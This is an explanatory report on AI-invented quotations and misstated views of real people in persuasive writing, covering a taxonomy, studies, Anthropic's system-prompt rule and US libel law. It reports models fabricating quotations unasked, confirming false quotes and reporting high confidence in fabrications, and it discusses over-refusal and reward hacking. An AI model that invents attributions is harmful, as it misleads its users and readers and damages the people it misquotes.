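# Invented quotations and misstated views of real people in persuasive text written by AI

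## What counts as putting words in someone's mouth

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns it learned from a vast body of text. Many people now use these models to write persuasive drafts, meaning any text intended to win readers over, such as op-eds, campaign letters, press releases and advertisements. In August 2026, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI to write an opinion column in The Wall Street Journal (Roush, *WSJ op-ed from hedge fund manager written by AI*, 2026).

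Persuasive texts often name real people, such as a senator who supports the writer's position or one who the writer thinks should. When an AI model writes such a text, it sometimes invents a quotation from a real person or credits them with a view they don't hold. People disagree about what models should do here. Some want them to refuse to invent quotations, some would leave the responsibility with whoever publishes the text, and some would allow only words that can be traced to a source. The disagreement is about attribution faithfulness, meaning how well the words and views a text credits to a person match what that person said and believes. A text can be unfaithful in several different ways.

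### Five kinds of misattribution

Senator Ana Ruiz is an invented politician whose whole record on charging drivers by the mile is one speech and one vote. In the speech she said, "People who drive more should pay more for the roads. But this bill punishes the farmer who lives far from town, and I will vote against it." She voted against it. A supporter of the charge asks a model for an op-ed in its favour, and the op-ed cites Ruiz.

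Suppose a draft says, "As Senator Ruiz put it, 'Every free mile is a mile our children will pay for,'" but Ruiz never said this. This is a *fabricated quotation*, meaning words in quotation marks that the named person never said or wrote. It would still be one if another senator had said the line. *QUILL* (2024), a framework for getting models to produce apt quotations, calls both invented lines and lines said by someone else "quotation hallucination". Lawyers have an older term, "false attribution", but it concerns whole works. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Adewumi, Habib and colleagues, 2024) uses it for wrongly presenting someone as a work's author. The paper tests whether models can name the writer of a passage from a novel, which is nearly the reverse of quoting a named person.

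An *altered quotation* starts from real words and changes them without saying so. The op-ed might quote Ruiz as saying that "people who drive more must pay more for the roads." Changing the original "should" to "must" turns a principle into a demand. Human editors trim quotations too, but by convention they mark cuts with an ellipsis and put substituted words in brackets. Software that polishes prose may leave its changes unmarked. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says that AI "fixed" some of the quotations in his book during editing.

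Another type is the *paraphrase placed in quotation marks*. The draft reports that Ruiz warned the bill "places an unfair burden on rural motorists." That is a decent summary of her second sentence and would be fine without the quotation marks, but with them the reader takes the wording for hers. Strictly, this is also a fabricated quotation, since she never said those words, but a separate name is useful because the meaning survives. The mistake is easy to make. In *I am admitting my mistake*, the journalist Peter Vandermeersch describes working from AI summaries of reports and printing as quotations what should have been paraphrase. He broke an ordinary rule of journalism, which the technology news site Ars Technica stated in its *Editor's Note* (2026) when it retracted an article: "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said."

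An *attributed stance* is a view credited to a named person, with or without quotation marks. It can be accurate, as in "Senator Ruiz believes that heavy users of the roads should pay more", which is a fair report of her speech. But "Senator Ruiz wants to abolish the fuel tax" is an error, because she has never spoken about the fuel tax and we can't infer her view of it from her vote. This kind of error is harder to catch than a false quotation because there is no exact wording to search for, and the checker has to know the person's record well enough to notice that the view is missing from it.

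The worst case for Ruiz is *position inversion*, crediting a person with the opposite of the view they hold. "Senator Ruiz backs the charge" contradicts both her speech and her vote. A writer can also do this while quoting her accurately. The op-ed could quote her first sentence exactly ("People who drive more should pay more for the roads"), stop there, and add that this is why she stands behind the bill. A program that compared the quotation with the transcript would find a perfect match. Conversely, an invented sentence about farmers and distance could convey her view quite accurately. Checking the words is therefore a separate task from checking the view.

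### How a model produces a quotation from memory

Suppose the model has no access to the internet and nobody has pasted in the speech. It has written "As Senator Ruiz told the chamber," and then an opening quotation mark. To continue, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the text now one token longer. If c is everything written so far and the quotation consists of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole quotation is

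P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

That product has no term for whether Ruiz said it. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the main stage of training, which rewards predicting the next word without modelling whether the text is true. The model also generates quotation marks by the same calculation as a comma, although readers take them to mean that the person said those words.

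Whether the model then produces Ruiz's real words depends on what it retained from training. If her speech had appeared on thousands of pages in the training data, her actual sentence might well be the most likely continuation. Models do reproduce very famous lines this way, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) illustrates memorized text with one from *The Great Gatsby*. Most of what most politicians say is not famous, so the likely continuation is a blend of the topic, the way senators talk, and the op-ed's argument so far. An op-ed in favour of a charge therefore makes a favourable sentence more likely.

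A model can learn the gist of Ruiz's position without learning her wording. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish verbatim memorization, which reproduces the exact tokens of a text, from factual memorization, which keeps the content but not the wording, and stylistic memorization, which keeps the manner but not the content. They trained several Llama and Gemma models on data in which about one text in twenty described made-up events, in styles such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They tested verbatim recall by giving a model the start of a document and checking whether it completed the last 50 tokens, and factual recall by asking questions. The conditions that favoured one did not always favour the other. Models learned facts least well from bare structured lists and better from varied documents, and they often learned facts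 and style with no verbatim recall. A model similarly encounters a senator's views in many differently worded reports, so one would expect it to retain the position and the senatorial manner but invent the wording.

The closest measurement of how models move from recall to invention comes from academic references. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 17 did not exist, and the other 68 were real papers with some details wrong. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a proxy for how often the paper appeared in the training text. It began to rise noticeably at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,200 the model reproduced the records almost word for word. The model got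 titles and first authors right at far lower citation counts than journals and page numbers. Niimi also shows an invented reference that seems to combine authors, a title and a journal from different real papers.

This evidence is about references and comes from one model, now old, but it extends fairly naturally to quotations. The same process produces recall, fabrication and many partly right outputs in between. A partly right quotation would have the right speaker and subject but the wrong words.

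Language models do not ordinarily flag which words they are recalling and which they are composing, and asking for such a flag afterwards may make things worse. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested four families of openly available models by asking them how confident they were in their answers. The models reported moderate confidence in correct answers and high confidence in fabrications. The usual score for this sort of test is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen fabricated one. These models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. A network's internal activity may contain some usable signal, but a user who asks "did she really say that?" should not put much weight on a confident yes.

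### Texts with a place for a quotation

Some kinds of writing conventionally include quotations. A press release usually quotes the chief executive in its second or third paragraph, and a testimonial is entirely a quotation. Op-eds are less predictable, but they commonly bring in an authority early to lend weight, or an opponent later to answer. A model trained on many press releases has learned where the quotation goes, so the most likely next token at that point may be a quotation mark, whether or not the model has a real quotation to supply.

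Experiments on references suggest how strong this pull can be. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Changing only the prompt to ask for citations sharply raised the rate of invented ones in the post-trained models but not in the original base models, and the gap between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers do not account for this, since a control prompt that asked for a longer answer but not for citations had a clearly smaller effect, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the preregistered one.

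Naboulsi's larger question was whether training rewards models for looking well sourced, and the answer was "possibly, but not proven", since models could have produced the same numbers by simply following the instruction. Under either explanation, models fill the place a request creates for a source, and a request for a press release creates a place for a quotation. Nobody in that experiment asked for quotations from people, so this is an analogy, though a close one.

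### What a search tool changes

Many models can now search for sources. The model writes a query, and a program runs it and adds the text of the resulting pages to the input from which the model predicts its next words. If those pages include Ruiz's speech, the model becomes likely to copy her exact sentence. This is an improvement, and it is the basis of grounding, the practice of tying what a model writes to source text that it has retrieved or been given.

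The model still writes the quotation by prediction, so the wording can differ from the source. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, gave several models the transcripts of ten made-up interviews and had them fill in several fields, including one for the parent's own words. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied the words exactly in 38 of 40 cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15 of 32. The sample is tiny and the instructions did not say that the copy had to be exact, but a person asked for someone's "own words" would know to copy them exactly without being told.

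When the instructions explicitly ask for word-for-word quotation, strong models copy very well, but their quotations often don't fully support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% of the claims had quotations that fully supported them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the shortfall was partial support, where the quotation covered only some of the claim. The equivalent in the Ruiz op-ed is using her genuine first sentence as evidence that she likes the bill.

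Search has its own risks. The page a model finds may be wrong. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), for example, traced a remark credited to a well-known actor to a satire page. Li and colleagues warn that a model can mix what it retrieves with what it remembers from training, so that a draft opens with a retrieved fact and ends with a remembered one. They also describe systems that write the answer first and search for support afterwards, which would mean writing a quotation from Ruiz before looking for a source.

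Sometimes the search tool is switched off. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from three Chinese families, all without internet access, and found that the newer ones cited far more. The share of references that were fake rose in some families and fell in one pairing, but the number of fakes per answer grew in every comparison. The paper conjectures that models used to searching keep citing when they cannot search, and make up what they would otherwise have found. The conjecture fits the rest of the evidence, and a model used to looking up what senators have said might likewise make up statements by Ruiz.

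### Three causes

The same false line attributed to Ruiz can get into the op-ed in three ways, and readers usually cannot tell which.

A user may ask for an invented quotation, for example by writing, "Give me a quote from Senator Ruiz endorsing the charge. She hasn't said anything like it, so make one up." People have very different reasons for such requests. A satirist wants a joke, a press officer in Ruiz's office wants a sentence for her to approve, and a campaigner may want to deceive voters. In each case the user knows, at least when asking, that the words are invented.

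A model may also invent a quotation without being asked to. For example, a user might request an op-ed without mentioning quotations and get one with a made-up quote from Senator Ruiz. The same applies when a user asks the model to "add a quote from Senator Ruiz," since someone who says that ordinarily wants a real one, or when a user asks it to tighten a paragraph and it rewrites her words. It can happen even when the user wants the exact text. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that an Ars Technica reporter pasted a blog post into ChatGPT, got back "a paraphrased version" of what its author had written, and didn't check it against the original. In these cases the user doesn't know that anything has been invented, and so has no particular reason to check.

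Finally, the user may supply a false quotation copied from a satire page, a partisan leaflet or another model's output, and ask the model to build the op-ed around it. The model has invented nothing, but it may well vouch for the quotation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal passages paired with pages that did not support them. In about two-thirds of the bad citations they accepted, the models also asserted that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point. Many of the passages contained word-for-word quotations, which are easy to check against the page. Among the hard cases of this kind that GPT-5 wrongly approved, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. That figure is a share of its wrong approvals, not a measure of how often it made them. Still, in those cases the model approved the quotation even though it had the page to compare.

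## The case for refusing to invent quotations

The simplest answer to invented quotations is a rule against writing them. A model following such a rule would argue for the mileage charge as forcefully as the user wanted, but it would not invent a quotation for Senator Ruiz, no matter who asked. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the clearest version of this rule in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or developer gives a model before the user's first message. Anthropic writes that Claude avoids "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures."

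### The sentence and its history

Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its chat apps, so anyone can trace the sentence's history. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), an archive covering July 2024 to April 2026, shows nothing like it in the 2024 prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those prompts addressed accidental errors by having Claude warn users that it might "hallucinate citations", but they did not address deliberately invented quotations.

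The rule first appeared on 24 February 2025 in the prompt for Sonnet 3.7, where it covered invented quotes attributed to "real public people or offices". (An entry for Haiku 3.5 headed October 2024 contains the same words, but it also names Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic must have edited it later.) By 22 May 2025, the prompt for Sonnet 4 used the slightly narrower phrase "real public figures", which arguably no longer covers a made-up statement from the Treasury or the mayor's office.

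The next change was mostly grammatical. Until April 2026 the rule was a separate sentence, next to one about creative writing. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a Russian-language page that gives the prompt in English, shows the two combined into one sentence in the prompt dated 28 May 2026. All three prompts in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from July, October and November, use the same wording. The last, dated 9 November, adds a long passage on helping people decide how to vote but leaves the quotation rule unchanged. It also lists Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so Opus 5 is no longer the company's newest model. The same rule is in the 1 September prompt for Fable 5.1, a more capable model than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

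Anthropic doesn't explain the sentence in the prompts. The programmer Simon Willison compares such lines in general to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did the foolish thing (*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, 2025). Perhaps Claude used to write fake endorsements on request. Anthropic may also have had elections in mind, since the Sonnet 3.7 prompt oddly included "election material" in a list of malicious code that Claude should not write. Anthropic later dropped that item and kept the rule about quotes.

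### What the sentence covers

The rule covers only invented quotes attributed to public figures in persuasive content. It doesn't apply to a neutral summary of Ruiz's record. Nor does it apply to the claim "Senator Ruiz backs the charge", which reverses her position and might do her more damage than an invented quote. Private individuals aren't protected either, although a shopkeeper has much the same complaint if a testimonial she never gave appears in an advertisement.

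"Fictional" most naturally describes a line that somebody knows is made up, so the instruction is hard to apply to a false quotation that a model produces from memory. Another passage in the Opus 5 prompt fits that case better. If Claude isn't certain that something it recalls is true, Anthropic wants it to say so and suggest a web search. Since models can be confident in their fabrications, this request probably catches only some of the errors.

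Anthropic also uses a fairly soft verb, writing that Claude "avoids" such content, while the child-safety rules in the same prompt use "NEVER". A rule with no exceptions therefore goes a little further than Anthropic's text.

The clause beside it is much broader. It says Claude is happy to write creative content about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures". Taken literally, that would forbid a biography. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to describe politicians' positions and what they have "actually said and done", so the clause must be about creative writing. Even on that reading, it discourages an affectionate short story about a president who never speaks in it. The arguments below are about persuasive texts with invented quotations, so they give this broader clause little support.

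### Where the rule applies

These prompts apply to Anthropic's own apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. A firm selling letter-writing software to campaigns writes its own system prompt and can leave the sentence out. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the current index page, describes the published text as one version, used in some app chats with web search turned off. The company doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on. According to Willison (2026), it also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, and an office worker might well draft a press release in Cowork.

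In its safety testing of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. That result covers many kinds of request together, so we can't tell how much this one sentence contributes.

### Does it fit with a default of helping?

In the Opus 4.8 prompt of May 2026, Anthropic introduced a default that Claude should decline only when helping would create a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm", which a merely edgy or playful request doesn't. The Opus 5 prompts repeat it. This default seems at first to conflict with the quotation rule. A made-up line from Ruiz in a flyer for a neighbourhood bake sale is persuasive content with a fictional quote, but it would do no serious harm.

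The bake sale shows that inventing a politician's words doesn't always carry a serious risk, so a better reply is that Claude can avoid inventing quotations without declining the request. It can write the whole op-ed, argue the case well, and leave a placeholder (a marked gap where a real quotation can go), which gives the user nearly everything they asked for. Anthropic plainly wants the op-ed written, because in the same prompts it tells Claude to make the best case for almost any political position and then present the opposing views.

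The two instructions conflict when the user insists and the stakes are trivial, and nothing in the prompt specifies which should take priority. A specific rule usually overrides a general default, and Anthropic kept the rule in the same revision that introduced the default, which suggests that it meant both to apply. The Fable 5.1 prompt has its refusal rules without that default, so the tension is weaker there.

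### Honesty and texts written for someone else

The rule against inventing quotations doesn't quite follow from honesty alone, at least on Anthropic's account of honesty. The company's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude. It sets a very high standard of honesty that rules out even white lies, but that standard applies only to sincere assertions, the things Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. A persuasive essay that a user requests isn't a sincere assertion, and neither is a part in a role-play that the user set up.

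That distinction is sensible, since otherwise Claude couldn't help a debating team. It also divides the problem into two cases. In the first, a user asks for an op-ed and gets an invented quotation that they didn't ask for. Honesty covers this case, because the user will naturally take the quotation as real, and so the model has misled the person it is working for. The user's request for a one-sided argument doesn't excuse this, because it wasn't a request for false evidence.

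If the user asks for a made-up quotation, though, the model doesn't deceive the user by writing one. The case for refusing then has to rest on the harm that Ruiz and the readers, who are outside the conversation, may suffer.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec. The December 2025 version allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience and barred content that exploits the traits of a particular person or group to manipulate their politics. It did not specifically address invented quotations. OpenAI's usage policies, which are addressed to customers, prohibit impersonation. That prohibition would cover a press release issued falsely in Ruiz's name. It less clearly covers an op-ed that misquotes her, since the writer uses their own name and only attributes a sentence to her.

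OpenAI's 2026 rules for campaigns allow people to use its models to draft remarks that a person will deliver. Defenders of a fixed rule against inventing quotations can use this to distinguish drafting a speech from making up a quotation. If a model drafts a speech for Ruiz, she reads it, changes what she dislikes and makes the words hers by saying them. A quotation invented for her in someone else's op-ed never becomes hers, because it is published as her words without her having said them.

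The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans impersonating a person without disclosure in order to deceive. Meta's terms for its Llama models ban defamatory content and impersonation without consent. None of Google, Meta or xAI seems to have published a rule as specific as Anthropic's. All these policies are mainly addressed to users, and a company normally enforces them after noticing a violation, whereas Anthropic's sentence instructs the model as it writes.

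However, the absence of this rule from other companies' public documents is weak evidence about what their models are told, because a company could have an identical rule in a prompt that nobody outside has seen. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. This is slightly overstated, since xAI posted prompts for its Grok chatbot in 2025.

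### Who gets hurt

Suppose the op-ed appears a week before Ruiz faces re-election, with the line "Every free mile is a mile our children will pay for." Farmers who supported her because she voted against the charge have reason to think she says one thing at home and another in the capital. She can deny saying it, but that takes time when she has little, and some of the people who read the op-ed won't see the denial. She also has some legal remedies, but they are slow.

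I think most people would still see an injury in an invented quotation that was accurate in substance, though a smaller one. Suppose a draft has a politician say, "I can't support a bill that makes country people pay for living in the country." She never said this but might well agree with it. Politicians choose when to speak, how strongly, and which arguments to lean on, and they sometimes choose to say nothing. Whoever invents the sentence makes those choices for her. Public figures have to put up with criticism, mockery and unfriendly summaries of their views. A rule against inventing quotations still allows the criticism and the summaries, while protecting her say over which words count as her own.

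Readers also have reason to complain. They know that an op-ed argues for one side, so they can allow for its bias and test its reasoning against their own. But a quotation is a report of fact, and most readers have no practical way to check it. When Ruiz appears to endorse the charge, a reader who trusts her may stop weighing the arguments and rely on her judgement instead. The writer has used the trust Ruiz built up over years to support something she opposes. The convention that quotation marks enclose real words holds in biased writing too, so readers' awareness of the bias does not excuse an invented quotation.

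An invented quotation can also corrupt the public record. Once a newspaper prints the line, other writers can cite the newspaper. A quotation website may pick it up, and a model with a search tool may later retrieve it and copy it perfectly. Tracing the words to a source is the usual safeguard, but it now works against Ruiz because a source exists. Invented quotations also make real ones easier to disown. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, writing about faked video and audio, called this the "liar's dividend". The more fakes people know about, the more plausible a politician sounds when dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The same reasoning applies to print, where there is often no recording to check.

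### Why a rule and not a judgement each time

None of this shows that every invented quotation is harmful. It could also support a looser policy, in which the model judges each request and refuses only the dangerous ones. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules. Its constitution reserves firm rules for cases where mistakes are serious enough that predictability matters, where case-by-case judgement may not be robust, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

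Invented quotations fit that description fairly well. A press officer who works for Ruiz and a campaigner who wants to smear her can send the same message, and the model cannot check who is typing. If the model will write the quotation for anyone who claims to work for her, the campaigner will claim to. A fixed rule removes the incentive to lie and is also easier to test. An outside researcher can ask for a hundred endorsements and count how many drafts contain invented quotations, without deciding how dangerous each one was.

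Scale also matters, because a company that sets a model's behaviour decides for everyone who will send a similar request, while a speechwriter who invents a quotation decides about only one text. In its constitution, Anthropic therefore suggests imagining the whole range of people who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that works best across all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 requests for an invented endorsement, 950 are harmless and 50 would lead to a published falsehood. Let c be the average harm done by refusing a harmless request and h the harm done by one published falsehood. If refusing prevents all 50 falsehoods, it is the better policy when 50h > 950c, or h > 19c. This overstates the benefit of refusing, because many of those 50 users would write the endorsement themselves. If refusing prevents only one in ten of the falsehoods, the condition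 becomes 5h > 950c, or h > 190c.

If the model offers a placeholder, c might be a minute of the user's time, and 190 minutes is a little over three hours. Ruiz's staff could easily spend longer than that finding a false endorsement, denying it and getting it corrected, and that leaves out the harm to the readers it misled. If the model instead refused to write the op-ed at all, c would be far larger and the rule much harder to defend. The result also depends on how many deceivers the refusal stops, which nobody seems to have measured.

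### Is the rule too broad?

An obvious objection to a fixed rule is that it blocks many harmless requests. A satirist may want a piece in which Ruiz declares war on bicycles. A teacher may want a fake campaign letter so that pupils can practise spotting the invented quotation. The press officer may want three draft quotes to show the senator, and many real quotations in press releases are written this way. Refusing harmless requests like these is called over-refusal, and people who encounter it often enough will reasonably stop using the model for such work.

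The best reply is that the rule prohibits very little. It applies only when a persuasive text attributes an invented quotation to a real person, and changing any one of those conditions usually solves the problem. The teacher can use an invented senator, as this report does, and the exercise works just as well. A writer who thinks Ruiz ought to support the charge can argue: "Senator Ruiz says that people who drive more should pay more. By her own principle, she should reconsider this bill." That uses her real words honestly, and it is probably a stronger argument than a made-up endorsement because readers can confirm the quotation with her office.

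The reply works less well for the press officer, because a placeholder is of little use to someone whose whole task is to fill it. A quote that Ruiz will read before anyone publishes it is a proposal, much like a draft speech, so calling it "fictional" seems wrong. A sensible version of the rule would let the model write the quote, clearly labelled as awaiting her approval. This would also let people get invented quotes by lying about working for her. The label reduces that risk somewhat, since a liar would have to delete it and could no longer blame the model for the result.

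Satire is an even harder case, because its invented lines are supposed to be unbelievable and a reader who gets the joke hasn't been deceived. Much satire is also meant to persuade, so Anthropic's sentence, read literally, covers it, and the clause about creative content covers most of the rest. Defenders of the rule can point out that jokes lose their context when people copy them, as happened with the actor's remark that fact-checkers traced to a satire page. That is a reason to be careful with deadpan lines that could pass as real, but a poor reason to refuse a sketch in which a senator declares war on bicycles. The rule is easier to defend if it makes an exception for obvious jokes.

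## The case for leaving responsibility with the writer

The press officer and the satirist both need words that Senator Ruiz has never said, so a fixed rule against inventing quotations serves them badly. The main alternative is to treat a language model as a drafting tool that writes what the user requests, including invented quotations, and to make whoever publishes the text responsible for it. Someone can hold this view and still think it wrong to misquote a senator, as long as they believe that law and professional norms already deal with misquotation, and do so at a better time, when the words reach the public.

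### Pencils, paper and printers

The fullest official statement of this view comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. In 2024 an FTC settlement barred Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews, from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC lifted the ban in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners quoted an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, who had since become their chairman. He had argued that the theory against Rytr would apply equally to anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers" or any other tool that somebody might use for a false advertisement.

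The analogy reflects a legal test. A US company can break consumer protection law by giving others the means to deceive, and the FTC listed three situations in which that has happened: the company supplied deceptive marketing material, sold something inherently deceptive, or had reason to know that a customer would use its product to break the law. The commissioners found none of these in the Rytr complaint. The service wasn't inherently deceptive, because a customer could use it to get a first draft of an honest review. Some users had generated thousands of reviews, but nobody had alleged that any were published.

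According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, Ferguson also warned that the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate "the inputs of speech". That limit leaves a company free to decide what its own model will write, so it doesn't count against Anthropic's rule. But the worry behind it partly applies, because a company that decides which sentences millions of people can get help with has a little of a censor's power, even if it uses that power well.

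OpenAI took a similar position when Mark Walters, a radio host, sued it for libel in Georgia. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, it described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool". OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, under which users agree to "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published." In OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), its lawyers cited an expert witness who thought it technically infeasible for a developer to monitor the accuracy of everything a model writes. This argument was more persuasive before ChatGPT could search the web. It also doesn't apply when a user asks the model to invent something, because the model can leave a placeholder without checking any facts.

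### Work that starts with invented words

A ghostwritten speech or press-release quotation becomes Ruiz's own once she approves it. If her office released the quotation before she approved it, it would be fabricated. So whether the quotation is genuine depends on what happens after the model has written it. This is probably the best argument for the drafting-tool view, since a model that refuses to draft the quotation blocks honest offices as well as dishonest ones.

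Debate preparation also requires inventing words for a real person. An aide plays the candidate's opponent and improvises answers the opponent has never given, preferably stronger than those she will give in the debate. The public never hears them. Well-funded campaigns hire people for this, but a first-time candidate for a town council might have only a chatbot, so a chatbot's refusal most hurts the candidates with the least help.

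Defenders of the drafting-tool view should accept, however, that it does not cover inventions the user didn't ask for. Unlike a pencil, a model can add sentences of its own. If it adds an endorsement from Ruiz unasked, the tool has malfunctioned, and its maker looks more like the supplier of deceptive material in the first of the FTC's situations. Defenders therefore disagree with a fixed rule mainly over inventions that the user knowingly asks for.

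### When a false quotation is libel

The leading American case on invented quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1991. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had sued over a profile of him by the journalist Janet Malcolm. The case concerned six passages she had printed as his words. None of them appeared in that form in more than 40 hours of taped interviews, although Malcolm said that some of their conversations were not taped.

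In the majority opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy described two ways a fabricated quotation can injure someone. It can attribute a false statement of fact to them, such as a confession to a crime they didn't commit. It can also suggest an ugly trait or an attitude they don't have, even if the quoted claim is true. Readers find self-damaging quotations especially easy to believe because people seldom speak against their own interests.

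Masson wanted the Court to treat any knowing change beyond grammar and syntax as a falsehood. The Court refused because reporters constantly tidy up speech. It held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement." Two of the six passages roughly illustrate the distinction. On tape, Masson said he had taken a family name because he "just liked it", and Malcolm printed "it sounded better", a difference the Court thought immaterial. He also said on tape that senior analysts considered him too junior to be seen with, but in the article he compared himself to "an intellectual gigolo", a change that a jury could find material.

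The Court also rejected the lower courts' protection for altered quotations that were a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Writers have that latitude when they describe an ambiguous source in their own words, but when they use quotation marks, they signal to readers that they aren't interpreting.

The test allows a good deal of change to Ruiz's words. Changing her "should" to "must" in the op-ed probably doesn't alter her meaning enough to fail. Putting quotation marks around "places an unfair burden on rural motorists" also passes, because that is what she meant. "Every free mile is a mile our children will pay for" fails, because it turns an opponent of the bill into a supporter. Quoting her real first sentence without the second does the same. Kennedy noted that an exact quotation can distort meaning when a writer takes it out of context, so the writer couldn't defend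 the quotation by pointing to the transcript.

The test also leaves out an injury that matters to the case for a fixed rule. If a writer invents a line that fits Ruiz's views, such as the one about country people paying for living in the country, Ruiz loses her say over her own words but has no libel claim. Journalists would still call the line a fabrication and expect a retraction.

Even if the change is material, Ruiz can win only if the false quotation also damages her reputation in the way libel law requires, and supporting a mileage charge is a respectable position. She would have to argue that the quotation makes her look two-faced, given her vote, and a court might not agree. Some states recognise a separate claim for "false light", which covers misleading portrayals that aren't defamatory, but she would still face the hardest part of the case.

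Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official suing for libel has had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term has nothing to do with spite. Carelessness is not enough, and the proof must be clear and convincing. Opponents of the standard hoped that the Supreme Court would revisit it this year, but the justices declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's appeal against CNN, according to Techdirt's *actual malice*.

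When a writer asks an AI to invent a quotation, the chat log may make this proof unusually easy. A campaigner who typed "She hasn't said anything like it, so make one up" has left a written record of knowing that the quotation was false. The law works fairly well against that person if Ruiz can find them and the quotation is defamatory.

### Parody

The Supreme Court gave parody strong protection in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock liquor advertisement containing an invented, obscene interview with Jerry Falwell, a well-known minister, with small print at the bottom identifying it as a parody. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the interview as fact, but it awarded him $100,000, plus punitive damages, for emotional distress.

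The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award with no dissent. It held that public figures cannot recover for emotional distress caused by a publication like this one unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell had urged an exception for material this outrageous. The justices replied that such an exception would lead jurors to punish views they disliked, and that political cartoonists have long tried to hurt their subjects.

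A sketch in which Ruiz declares war on bicycles would be very safe under this ruling. A deadpan paragraph in which she endorses the mileage charge would be less safe, even on a humour site, because a reasonable reader might believe it. The test in American law is therefore what readers would believe, which is close to the exception for obvious jokes that a fixed rule needs anyway. This is a good reason for models to write parody on request, but it doesn't support writing a convincing fake.

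### Suing the company that made the model

If the drafting-tool view is right, the writer, not the model's maker, should answer for a false quotation. American courts have not settled this, and the case that came closest to testing it, Walters, was a poor test.

A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge in Walters's defamation suit ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds described in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025). The journalist had seen repeated warnings about errors and didn't believe the output. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone acted with actual malice, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

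Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a model known to make things up. The judge answered that this argument would make developers liable for every error, however much care they took. She gave weight to evidence that OpenAI's precautions led the industry. Goldman calls her reasoning a mixed blessing, since it lets the largest company more or less set the standard by which courts will judge it.

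OpenAI used the "private drafting tool" argument to claim that showing text to the user who requested it isn't publication. The judge never explained her view of that argument. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court denied OpenAI's early motion to dismiss without giving reasons and later ruled on other grounds. The facts also differed from those of an op-ed, where thousands of readers see the quotation but not ChatGPT's warnings. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects the harder cases to be those in which people republish an output widely. She adds that a claimant in England would have to show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when only one person saw the words and didn't believe them.

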